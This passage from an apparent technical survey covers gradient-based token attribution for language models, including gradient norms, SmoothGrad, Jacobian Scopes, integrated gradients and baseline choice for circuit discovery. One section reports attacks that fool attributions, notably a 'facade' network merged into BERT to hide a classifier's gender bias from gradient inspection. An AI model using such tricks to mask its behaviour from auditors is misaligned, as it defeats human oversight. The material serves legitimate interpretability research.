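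The local gradient is still informative about real word changes. HotFlip, a 2018 method, uses the gradient to choose replacements that should do the most damage. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with random replacement of the same number of tokens, which is a weak baseline. HotFlip disrupted GPT-2's output and internal states more, and the effect on outputs was consistent across all six models tested.

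### What a norm leaves out

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, show what the L2 norm of a token's gradient measures. Among all changes $\delta$ to an embedding of length at most $\varepsilon$, the largest first-order effect is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} g_t \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert_2$$

The maximum occurs when $\delta$ points along the gradient. Reversing $\delta$ gives an equally large effect in the other direction, which is why the norm has no sign.

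It is also a worst case, and an actual word change may come nowhere near it. For the example token, the norm is about 0.63. The move to (1, 2) has length 3.6, so its effect could be as large as 2.3, but the estimate was 1.4. With 768 dimensions the gap is potentially much wider, since a random direction typically achieves only about 4% of the maximum. (Differences between words aren't random directions, so the real figure may be higher.)

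Losing the sign matters when tokens push the output in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues kept the sign by summing the entries of each token's attribution, then removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens from questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, removing tokens with strongly negative scores made the models favour the preferred answer more, and removing those with strongly positive scores made them favour it less. A norm would have ranked both groups together at the top. The study used integrated gradients, but a norm discards the sign of any gradient score.

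PEAP's mask doesn't need the sign of a token's score, but a norm can also hide cancellation between positive and negative entries within a single token. Liu and colleagues use the entry-by-entry L2 norm when they compute input × gradient as a comparison method. Under the same reading, PEAP's formula gives the example token a score of 0.85 instead of 0. The nonzero score could be an advantage for a mask, since the token matters when a different word replaces it.

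### Explanations that change while predictions don't

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny changes to a photograph that keep the predicted label the same but alter the saliency map as much as possible. They found such changes for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to relevance propagation. In some cases the highlighted region moved away from the object altogether.

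A small change to an input can change its saliency map. One explanation is that the network's function consists of many nearly flat pieces that meet at angles. If an input is near a join, a small step can take it across, and the gradient then points in a new direction. If so, the changed map may correctly describe the network at the new input. Two nearly identical photographs can get the same label even though the network behaves differently around each one, so part of the fragility may come from the network rather than the attribution method.

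*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) later applied the attack to text, replacing words with near-synonyms while keeping the predicted class the same. Across five datasets and six types of model, including BERT, the attack made the word scores from saliency maps, integrated gradients and attention weights much less similar to the original scores. In one example, a news story keeps its label and the model's confidence falls only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the old and new integrated gradients scores is −0.07.

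That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of its supposed synonyms replaces "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", and a model could reasonably rely on different words after such a change. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022), which appeared half a year later, accounts for this by measuring the change in attributions relative to how noticeable the edit is. It still found that word substitutions could produce very different attributions without changing the model's confidence. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extended such attacks to models that combine images and text.

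It is also possible to leave the input alone and tamper with the model. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, trained a small extra network, which they call a facade, to give every class the same score but to have large gradients at a chosen token. They then added its outputs to those of a BERT classifier:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = f_{\text{orig}}(x) + g(x)$$

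This works because a function can be nearly constant and still be steep. For instance, $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never gets above 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. The facade $g$ hardly affects which class the model predicts, but it dominates the gradient.

On sentiment classification, the merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. Each token's attribution score was the absolute value of input × gradient as a share of the total. The first word of the sentence had the highest score in 8.3% of cases in the original model and 99.5% in the merged model. With integrated gradients, that figure rose much less, from 2.2% to 2.8%. When the researchers also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, it reached 47.8% on sentiment classification but only 5.6% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

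They also showed how someone might use this to hide a bias. A classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and physicians relied on gender, and its gradient scores for pronouns such as "he" and "her" were 15% above the average token's. After they merged a facade into the classifier, those scores fell to 56% below average.

GPT-2 small wasn't designed to deceive the researchers who study it, so these experiments don't establish how often gradients mislead in ordinary work. They do show that a model's correct predictions are no evidence that its gradients are trustworthy. Circuit discovery has some protection because researchers test the finished circuit by patching, and a circuit built around irrelevant tokens should do badly on that test.

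### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the repair that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla M(x + \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

For images, they recommend a noise level $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, which require 50 backward passes. They judged the results by eye, reasoning that no true saliency map exists to compare with. On a random sample of 200 images, they found the smoothed maps more coherent.

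The method averages the gradient, so rapid, random fluctuations cancel. This works only if the averaging comes before the norm, since norms are never negative and can't cancel.

Smoothing does little to correct for saturation. In the ReLU example, the input is 2 and the slope is nonzero only below 1. With noise at 20% of the range from 0 to 2, a copy has a nonzero slope only if it falls at least 2.5 standard deviations below the input. About 0.6% of copies do, so the averaged gradient is 0.006, while the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5. More noise would help, but the copies would then bear little resemblance to the original input. Smilkov and colleagues treat saturation as a separate problem for other methods. Smoothing also failed to protect against the facade, which made the first word rank highest in 98.3% of cases.

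SmoothGrad's noise can introduce its own errors. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy images contain pixel values outside the valid range, and estimates that this affects almost every SmoothGrad map. For text, a valid range is hard to define, because a token's embedding plus noise is generally not the embedding of any token.

### Changing what the gradient measures

Liu and colleagues keep a single gradient at the prompt, but they let the researcher choose which feature of the prediction to differentiate. Let $y$ be the model's last internal vector at the final position, just before the unembedding matrix $W$ turns it into logits. The Jacobian $J_t$ is the matrix of slopes that relates each entry of $y$ to each entry of the embedding at position $t$. Computing all of it would take hundreds or thousands of backward passes. Choosing one direction $v$ in the space of $y$ reduces this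 to one:

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$$

They propose three directions.

| Scope | Direction v | What the score explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The target token's row of W | The target token's logit |
| Fisher | The direction in which a small step changes the predicted probabilities most | The whole distribution over next tokens |
| Temperature | The direction of y itself | The model's confidence |

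Semantic Scope is the familiar gradient norm. For the prompt about Mary and John, $v$ would be the "Mary" row minus the "John" row, and the score would equal $\lVert g_t \rVert_2$.

Fisher Scope is more original. The natural way to measure a change in a whole distribution is KL divergence, which is zero when the distribution hasn't changed and positive otherwise. Since the unaltered prompt sits at this minimum, the gradient of the divergence there is zero for every token. The curvature isn't, and for a small change $\delta$ to one embedding,

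$$\text{KL}(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} J_t^{\top} F J_t\,\delta, \qquad F = W^{\top}\left(\text{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right)W$$

Here $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Fisher Scope sets $v$ to the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. On 1,000 passages with Llama-3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average. Using up to 256 directions made the token ranking only marginally more faithful, and each additional direction requires another backward pass.

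Temperature Scope uses the fact that the logits are $W y$. If $y$ gets longer without changing direction, all the logits scale up by the same factor and the distribution becomes more sharply peaked. The score therefore identifies tokens that affect the length of $y$. Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts that are series of numbers, where the spread of the forecast matters more than the probability of any one value.

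These choices deal with saturation at the output. The matrix in the middle of $F$ has $p(1-p)$ on its diagonal, so $F$ shrinks as the model becomes confident, but Fisher Scope keeps only a direction of fixed length. Inside the model, however, $J_t$ is still an ordinary gradient. If an attention head has saturated, the slope through it is close to zero for every choice of $v$. The scores still describe tiny changes, involve no averaging and have no sign. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method linearizes the network around the prompt.

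Fisher and Temperature Scopes do better than older gradient scores in most of their tests, but those tests evaluate how tokens are ranked for the prediction as a whole. A circuit for IOI concerns only the choice between "Mary" and "John". A token that makes the model expect a name, but not a particular one, could have a large effect on the distribution and almost none on that choice. Temperature Scope also gave elevated scores to the start of some long prompts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to "attention sinks", the tendency of heads to put a lot of attention on the first few tokens whatever they are. In PEAP, this might wrongly add the opening word to the mask.

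### Adding the second derivative

Another approach is to measure how the gradient changes. For attribution patching, Zhang and Wang estimate every head's effect from the gradient, flag the estimates that look unreliable, and add a second-order correction only to those. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) scores a language model's input tokens by combining second derivatives with the change in the output distribution from masking each token.

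Second derivatives help when a slope changes gradually between the prompt and the replacement, but they can vanish along with the gradient. The function $\log(1 + e^z)$, for example, is nearly flat when $z$ is very negative. At $z = -10$, its slope and second derivative are both about 0.000045, so the curvature there is no more useful than the gradient. Pramanik and colleagues use this same function to argue that second derivatives remain informative where gradients vanish. The masking part of their score can still detect the token's effect, because it runs the model on a changed input.

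The problem is worse in the ReLU example, because every derivative at x = 2 is zero, so no correction computed from them can work. All of the slope that produced the output is below x = 1, so a method has to evaluate the model there to find it.

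## Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) evaluates the gradient at many points between a baseline and the input, so it can detect changes in the output that occur before the model saturates. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed it along with axioms they thought every attribution method should satisfy. In theory, the scores add up to the whole change in the output between the baseline and the input, but on a real language model they can fall well short.

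### Adding up the slopes

For a function of one variable, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

$$F(x) - F(x') = (x - x')\int_0^1 F'\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. The change in the output equals the distance travelled times the average slope along the way. In the earlier ReLU example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the average slope from 0 to 2 is 0.5, so IG assigns x a score of 1, the full change.

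The fourteen-token prompt about Mary and John has 10,752 variables, 768 for each token. IG moves all of them at once along a straight line, $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. By the chain rule, the metric changes along this line at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}M(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial M(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ turns the left side into $M(x) - M(x')$ and leaves one term per variable on the right. That term is the variable's score:

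$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores therefore add up to the total change in the metric, a property called completeness. Adding up a token's 768 scores gives one signed number per token:

$$\text{IG}(t) = (e_t - e'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_t} M(\gamma(\alpha))\,d\alpha$$

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this dot-product form to score the input tokens of a model from the company Guide Labs. Suppose a token has embedding (3, −1), the baseline is zero and the average gradient is (0.3, 0.2). Its two entries score 0.9 and −0.2, which sum to a token score of 0.7. An L1 norm would instead give 1.1, and token scores computed that way no longer add up to the change in the metric. Liu and colleagues compare their own method with a version of IG that takes an L2 norm, so the IG scores in their comparison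 have no sign and do not satisfy completeness.

IG also works in the earlier case of two redundant tokens, $f(x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs at 1, where gradients and single-token removal both fail. The two inputs rise together along the straight line from zero, and the output stops rising halfway, so each token scores 0.5.

### The algorithm

Computers can't evaluate the integral exactly, so in practice it becomes a sum over $m$ steps:

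$$\text{IG}(t) \approx (e_t - e'_t)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_t} M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

1. Choose the target metric, a baseline embedding for each token, and $m$.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $m$, move every embedding a fraction $k/m$ of the way from its baseline to its actual value. Run the model forward, then run one backward pass to get the gradient at every token.
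3. Average the $m$ gradients for each token and take the dot product with $e_t - e'_t$.
4. Run the model once on the baseline, and check that the token scores add up to $M(x) - M(x')$.

Integrated gradients takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes, plus one forward pass for the baseline. A longer prompt increases the compute per pass but not the number of passes, because all the token embeddings move from the baseline to the input together.

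With a zero baseline and a single step, the sum contains only the gradient at the prompt itself, so IG reduces to input × gradient, as Sarpong and Commey note. In the ReLU example, one step gives a score of 0, five steps give 0.8, twenty give 0.9 and two hundred give 0.99 (counting the slope at the corner as zero). The sum is always too low because the right-hand Riemann rule takes each gradient at the far end of its interval, where the function may already be flat. Taking gradients at the midpoints would give the correct score of 1 with only two steps, though that depends on the corner being exactly halfway along the path.

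The quadrature rule sets the position and weight of each point. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, a PyTorch implementation, defaults to 50 steps with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces the points unevenly and is very accurate for smooth functions. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) chooses the points to minimize the error and reports that this can reduce computation by up to a factor of four.

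The number of steps needed depends on the model. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. Language models seem to need step counts toward the upper end. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 and settled on 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly. *XU-RS* (2026) integrated from 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. Captum's default of 50 is low by comparison, and Captum reports the completeness error only if the user requests it.

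Even 500 steps would be affordable for PEAP's fifteen masks, at a total of 7,500 forward and backward passes.

### What the completeness check can detect

The error in the check is called the residual:

$$r = \left|\sum_t \text{IG}(t) - \big(M(x) - M(x')\big)\right|$$

According to a theorem in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), the residual equals the error in approximating the path integral if the function is continuously differentiable. The theorem should cover GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B because they use smooth activation functions instead of the ReLU used in older networks. The obvious remedy for a large residual is to add integration steps.

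A small residual is weaker evidence, because it measures only the error in the total. If one token's score is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, the errors cancel and the residual is zero. A program that assigned the whole change to the word "When" would also pass. The check can show that the integral needs more steps, but it can't show that each token's score is correct.

### What the axioms rule out

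Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG by its properties because they distrusted experiments. For instance, removing pixels may lower a classifier's score because the training data contained no images damaged in this way.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the prompt and baseline differ in one input and give different outputs, that input gets a nonzero score | Gradients and input × gradient, which give 0 in the ReLU example |
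| Sensitivity (b) | An input that never affects the output gets zero | Splitting the change equally among all tokens |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with identical outputs for every input get identical scores | Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT |
| Completeness | Scores add up to the change from the baseline | Gradient norms, and input × gradient on nonlinear models |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores | Any score that ends with a norm or an absolute value |
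| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values, in both the prompt and the baseline, get equal scores | Paths that change one such input before the other |

Because of linearity, a token's score for the IOI logit difference is its score for the "Mary" logit minus its score for the "John" logit. A researcher can compute the two scores separately to see whether a token raises the logit for one name or lowers it for the other.

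Implementation invariance is harder to assess in circuit discovery than in explaining predictions, where it seems clearly desirable because two networks that always agree should get the same explanation. A circuit describes an implementation, so two models that compute the same function using different positions would need different circuits. IG would still give them identical token scores. Plain gradients have the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer them, but no implementation-invariant score can fully show where a circuit needs separate positions.

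### Is IG the only such method?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is, in two steps. The first concerns path methods, which replace the straight line with some other route from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Every path from the baseline to the input gives the same total attribution, but the split between inputs depends on the path. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input 0.5. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, because the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ increases. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claims that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and that among path methods, only the straight line satisfies symmetry.

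Both steps have gaps. The first relies on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing, where several parties divide the cost of a joint project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that in cost sharing, costs never fall when someone demands more, and nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as an input grows, and attributions can be negative, so the theorem doesn't apply to neural networks.

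They also show that the claim is false if "path methods" has its meaning from Friedman's theorem, which covers only routes on which no input reverses direction and averages over such routes. For $x_1x_2$, a route can go once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), before continuing through (1, 0) to (1, 1). This route gives $x_1$ a score of −1 and $x_2$ a score of 2. The total is still 1, and the route satisfies all four axioms. But the function never decreases when either input rises, so a negative score makes little sense, and no route on which inputs never reverse direction could produce one.

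Adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity fixes this problem. It requires that no input get a negative score if the output never falls as inputs move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. With this axiom, Lundstrom and colleagues proved that every method satisfying completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) is an average over paths on which no input moves back towards its baseline. IG is not the only such method. The Shapley value, for example, averages over every order in which the inputs can switch one at a time from baseline to actual value.

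Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found the gap in the second step. Symmetry restricts the path only when two inputs have the same baseline value and the same actual value. Otherwise the path need not be straight, and they give a formula for one that isn't. The restriction rarely applies to token embeddings, because two entries of an embedding are almost never exactly equal. Lerma and Lucas still see no reason to abandon the straight line, which is the simplest path that works.

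They also corrected the proof of completeness. The original proof required only that the function be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so IG would give it a score of 0 even though it climbs from 0 to 1. Completeness does hold if the function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and has a gradient at almost every point of the path.

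Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, later proved several uniqueness results that avoid these problems.

| Methods considered | Properties that only IG has |
|---|---|
| Those that follow one route without turning back | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
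| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and symmetric monotonicity (plus non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks) |
| All methods with a baseline, on analytic functions (a class of very smooth functions) | A particular way of dividing credit for products of powers, and continuity |

Affine scale invariance means that changing an input's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores unchanged. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input's credit is proportional to its size. Symmetric monotonicity means that if the output is never more sensitive to one input than to another, the first gets no more credit per unit of change than the second.

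For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a baseline of zero, IG gives $x_1$ a hundred times as much credit as $x_2$, because $x_1$ appears in the product a hundred times as often. The Shapley value splits the credit equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider IG's division more equitable here, but someone who only wants to know the effect of setting an input to zero might disagree, since zeroing either one makes the product zero.

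None of these properties is specific to language. Proportionality makes more sense for money than for embedding entries, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best attribution method exists. A more relevant argument for using IG on embeddings is that their axes are somewhat arbitrary. If we rotate or stretch the embedding space and adjust the model to match, IG's token scores stay the same, while norm-based scores can change. The forum post *Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method* argues for IG on similar grounds. Its proof sketch also starts from Friedman's theorem, so it probably needs the same repair.

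### When the scores don't add up

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested how much IG's scores depend on choices that researchers often leave unstated. An "attribution contract" states five of these choices: the number being explained, which output that number belongs to, what stays fixed, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive credit.

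Most of the experiments used OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Nguyen had the model answer 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in up to 16 tokens each, and explained the logit of each generated token. He used a baseline of zero and approximated the integral with a right-hand sum.

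Nguyen measured the residual on 60 of the questions as a share of the total change in the logit. The median was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50, and still 47% with 200. More steps should reduce the error of an integral, so something else was wrong.

The router was the main cause. As the embeddings move from zero to their actual values, the router switches experts, and the output can jump. Gradients don't capture these jumps. If a function is flat except for a jump from 0 to 1, every gradient on the path is zero, so IG gives a score of 0 however many steps it takes. The steepness condition in Lerma and Lucas's proof excludes such jumps.

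Nguyen then froze the routing, so that at every step the model used the experts it had chosen for the real prompt. Only the continuous weights on those experts could still vary. The median residual was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. The residual was lower than with normal routing on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200. However, these scores explain a slightly different model, one whose routing never changes.

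Even 17% is well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind. A bug is unlikely, because the same code was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model. Some of the remaining error may come from using too few steps or from running the model in a low-precision format. In pilot tests, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B behaved similarly, and freezing didn't bring the residual close to zero there either.

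For comparison, Nguyen ran IG on Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds. Its choice of which blanks to fill stays fixed during attribution. The residual of the base version fell from 97% with one step to 26% with 128 and 18% with 256. A version trained to follow instructions reached 13% with 2,048 steps, with small increases along the way. This fits the explanation about routing but doesn't isolate it, since the two models differ in many other ways. (Nguyen works at Guide Labs, which developed Steerling.)

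GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B have no routers, so this failure can't affect the circuits that Haklay and colleagues found. It would affect the same pipeline on a mixture-of-experts model, and adding integration steps wouldn't fix it.

### Which number, and which tokens

Nguyen also computed attributions for the logit, log-probability and probability of the same output token. The three sets of attributions ranked the prompt's tokens quite differently.

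| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The gradients explain why. The logit depends only on the output token itself. The log-probability also depends on its competitors, so its gradient subtracts an average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability times the probability $p$:

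$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

At any single point, these last two gradients differ only by a constant factor, so input × gradient would rank the tokens identically for both. IG doesn't, because $p$ changes along the path, and explaining the probability gives more weight to the parts where $p$ is higher. That pair had the lowest correlation of the three, so the choice between these metrics matters for IG.

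The results also depended on which tokens could receive credit. When every earlier token could, the question got only 25% of the total absolute attribution, the system prompt got 10%, and the answer the model had written so far got 29%. The remaining 36% went to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Much of that went to the start-of-text token, which acts as an attention sink.

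It can be correct to credit the model's own earlier words when explaining why it wrote the next one. "Le chien est", for example, makes "noir" a grammatical continuation. But someone who wants to know which English word "noir" translates needs scores for the prompt alone. Nguyen calls confusing these two questions the self-attribution fallacy. To get prompt-only scores, Nguyen set the baseline of each generated token equal to its actual embedding. The difference $e_t - e'_t$ is then zero, so the token gets no credit but still influences the prediction. The new ranking of the prompt tokens correlated with the old one at 0.63, and only about half of the top five stayed the same.

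Despite the large residuals, the rankings were informative. Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, or added them back in that order, and compared the effect with random orders. IG did better on 91% of the output tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. Random order is a weak baseline, though, and Nguyen didn't test whether a plain gradient would have done just as well.

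The size of the residual was only weakly related to these results, with correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. A ranking can still be useful despite a large error in the total if the error is similar for every token, or if it falls on tokens whose rank isn't in doubt. Completeness is therefore a poor test of whether a ranking is useful. Impossibility theorems about complete attribution methods don't apply where completeness fails.

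### Using IG to mark tokens for a circuit

Token scores for a circuit should explain the circuit's own target metric. If the circuit has to reproduce the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits, token scores for the probability of "Mary" measure something else and may put different tokens in the mask. Greater-Than uses a difference of probabilities, so its token scores should explain that difference, even though IG will then give more weight to the parts of the path where those probabilities change most.

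Template tokens and the start-of-text token need separate treatment because a single attention sink with a very large score could push all other tokens below PEAP's threshold. Using each such token's own embedding as its baseline prevents this. Sundararajan and colleagues did something similar in their translation experiment, where they left the start and end markers in place.

Researchers should also report the number of steps and the residual. Sarpong and Commey include the step count and convergence checks in their reporting checklist, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) shows why these also matter when IG is applied inside a model. It combined IG with attribution patching to explain a stated KL divergence, and compared how similar the resulting attributions were. With one step, the difference it was looking for was 0.06, and the 95% confidence interval included zero.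 The difference was 0.31 with four steps and 0.26 with the seven steps used in the main analysis. A researcher who used only one step might have concluded that there was no effect.

The most direct check is to double the number of steps and see whether any token crosses the threshold, since a mask contains only ones and zeros. A large residual may not matter for the schema if the mask stays the same. If the residual stays large however many steps are added, the model's output probably jumps somewhere on the path, and the attributions no longer sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, as the completeness axiom requires.

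## Choosing the baseline and the path for text

Integrated gradients divides the difference between the model's output on the prompt and its output on the baseline among the input tokens. Changing the baseline changes this difference, so the same prompt and metric can yield quite different token scores. For images, a black picture is a fairly natural way to represent missing information. GPT-2 small has no equivalent, because its training didn't make any particular embedding represent a missing word. The path is also a problem, because integrated gradients computes gradients at points between the baseline and the prompt that aren't the embeddings of any word.

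### Between the words

With a zero baseline, the embedding of "Mary" halfway along the straight line points in its usual direction but is half as long. If the researcher zeroes only the word embeddings, GPT-2 small still adds its position vectors at full strength, so inputs near the baseline consist almost entirely of position vectors. Training never included such inputs, so the model's behaviour on them is more or less accidental. IG still gives the gradients there the same weight as gradients near the real prompt.

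A gradient computed far from any word's embedding isn't necessarily misleading. The clearest measurements of the path's effect come from genetics, where the inputs are also discrete and have learned embeddings. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) compares IG's straight line with a path through the genotypes of real people, using a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. On the straight line, gradients were on average 2.5 times as large and varied almost ten times as much from step to step. The two paths' rankings of the variants had a correlation of only 0.41. The dataset had just 217 people, and a language model may vary more smoothly between its inputs, but the path can clearly change the explanation.

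### The question behind each baseline

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists several possible baselines for language models (zero, padding, mask and average embeddings, and random text) and tells students to justify their choice. One way to justify a baseline is to state what the resulting scores would explain.

| Baseline | The scores explain the change from | Main problem for GPT-2 or Llama |
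|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | An input with no word vectors | The model never saw one in training |
| Padding token | A string of filler | Training doesn't teach the model to treat filler as missing words |
| Mask token | A text with its words hidden | Only models that learned from masked text have one |
| Average embedding | The same blend of all words at every position | The blend isn't a word |
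| Many sampled prompts | The average output on those prompts | Hundreds or thousands of gradients |
| Counterfactual prompt | One specific alternative | Words shared by both prompts score zero |

A zero baseline remains common. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used one with 50 steps to find which words make Phi-3 models classify a text as "Evaluation" rather than "Deployment". The study then discarded the instruction tokens' scores so that only the text received credit. But a zero baseline for the whole prompt also removes the instruction, so the model hasn't yet received the question in the early part of the path. Using the instruction's own embeddings as its baseline would have kept the question in place throughout.

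Padding tokens fill out short texts so that a batch has equal lengths. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that a padding embedding is untrained and might happen to lie close to a word with a specific meaning. The mask token is different in models such as BERT, which learned to fill in masked words and so had to treat the mask as a gap. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, checked how neutral each token is by feeding a model nothing else. With 25 to 100 mask tokens the output was between 0.05 and 0.08, and with the same number of padding tokens it was between 0.69 and 1.12. (With a single token there was hardly any difference, at 1.36 and 1.40.)

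GPT-2 has no padding or mask token. Researchers often use its end-of-text marker as padding, but such markers can act as attention sinks. Liu and colleagues therefore avoided start and end markers when choosing filler tokens for a deletion test, although Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text marker.

The average embedding at least isn't an extreme value. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), a training method that hides some tokens from an ordinary language model during further training, gives some indirect evidence in its favour. Gradients often became infinite when a zero vector replaced the hidden tokens, and using the average embedding of the vocabulary instead eliminated the problem. These gradients were used to update the model rather than to explain it, but they suggest that zero is an unusually bad place to compute a gradient.

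Averaging over many baselines, a method known as expected gradients, avoids relying on any single reference. Each sample uses a random reference prompt $x'$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the line from it to the actual prompt:

$$\text{EG}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\Big[(e_t - e'_t)\cdot\nabla_{e_t} M\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\Big]$$

The scores add up to $M(x)$ minus the average of $M$ over the reference prompts. In the genotype study, averaging over references made the ranking of the top variants much less dependent on the baseline, cutting the ranking's variance from 68,400 to 21,300. A stable average takes many samples, though. For a Llama model, *XU-RS* drew 1,024 samples from each of three collections of 1,024 reference prompts, for a total of 3,072 gradients per question. Random prompts also differ from the actual one in grammar, length and topic, so much of the score may reflect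 differences unrelated to "Mary" or "John".

### The same prompt with other names

A counterfactual baseline removes those irrelevant differences. In the prompt about Mary and John, Haklay and colleagues' counterfactual changes only three of the fourteen tokens, replacing "Mary" with "Dan", the first "John" with "David" and the second with "Sarah". At the other eleven, $e_t - e'_t$ is a vector of zeros. IG multiplies the average gradient by this difference, so those tokens score zero however large their gradients are.

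The table illustrates this with two-dimensional embeddings. For simplicity, both paths in the table have the same average gradient, though they wouldn't in a real model.

| Token | Embedding | Embedding in the counterfactual | Average gradient | Score from zero | Score from counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (becomes "Dan") | (3, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Final "to" (unchanged) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0 |

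The zero baseline gives "to" credit because removing it would probably disrupt the sentence, while the counterfactual baseline gives it none because it appears in both prompts. The counterfactual baseline is more relevant for finding out how the model picks between the names. It also leaves out GPT-2 small's fixed preference for "John", to the extent that it affects both prompts equally.

The same property affects *LIG* (2026), which applies IG inside individual transformer layers. When a token's own vector is the reference, that token's contribution to itself is zero by construction. *LIG* fills this gap with an estimate scaled from the zero baseline, so its scores mix comparisons with two different baselines.

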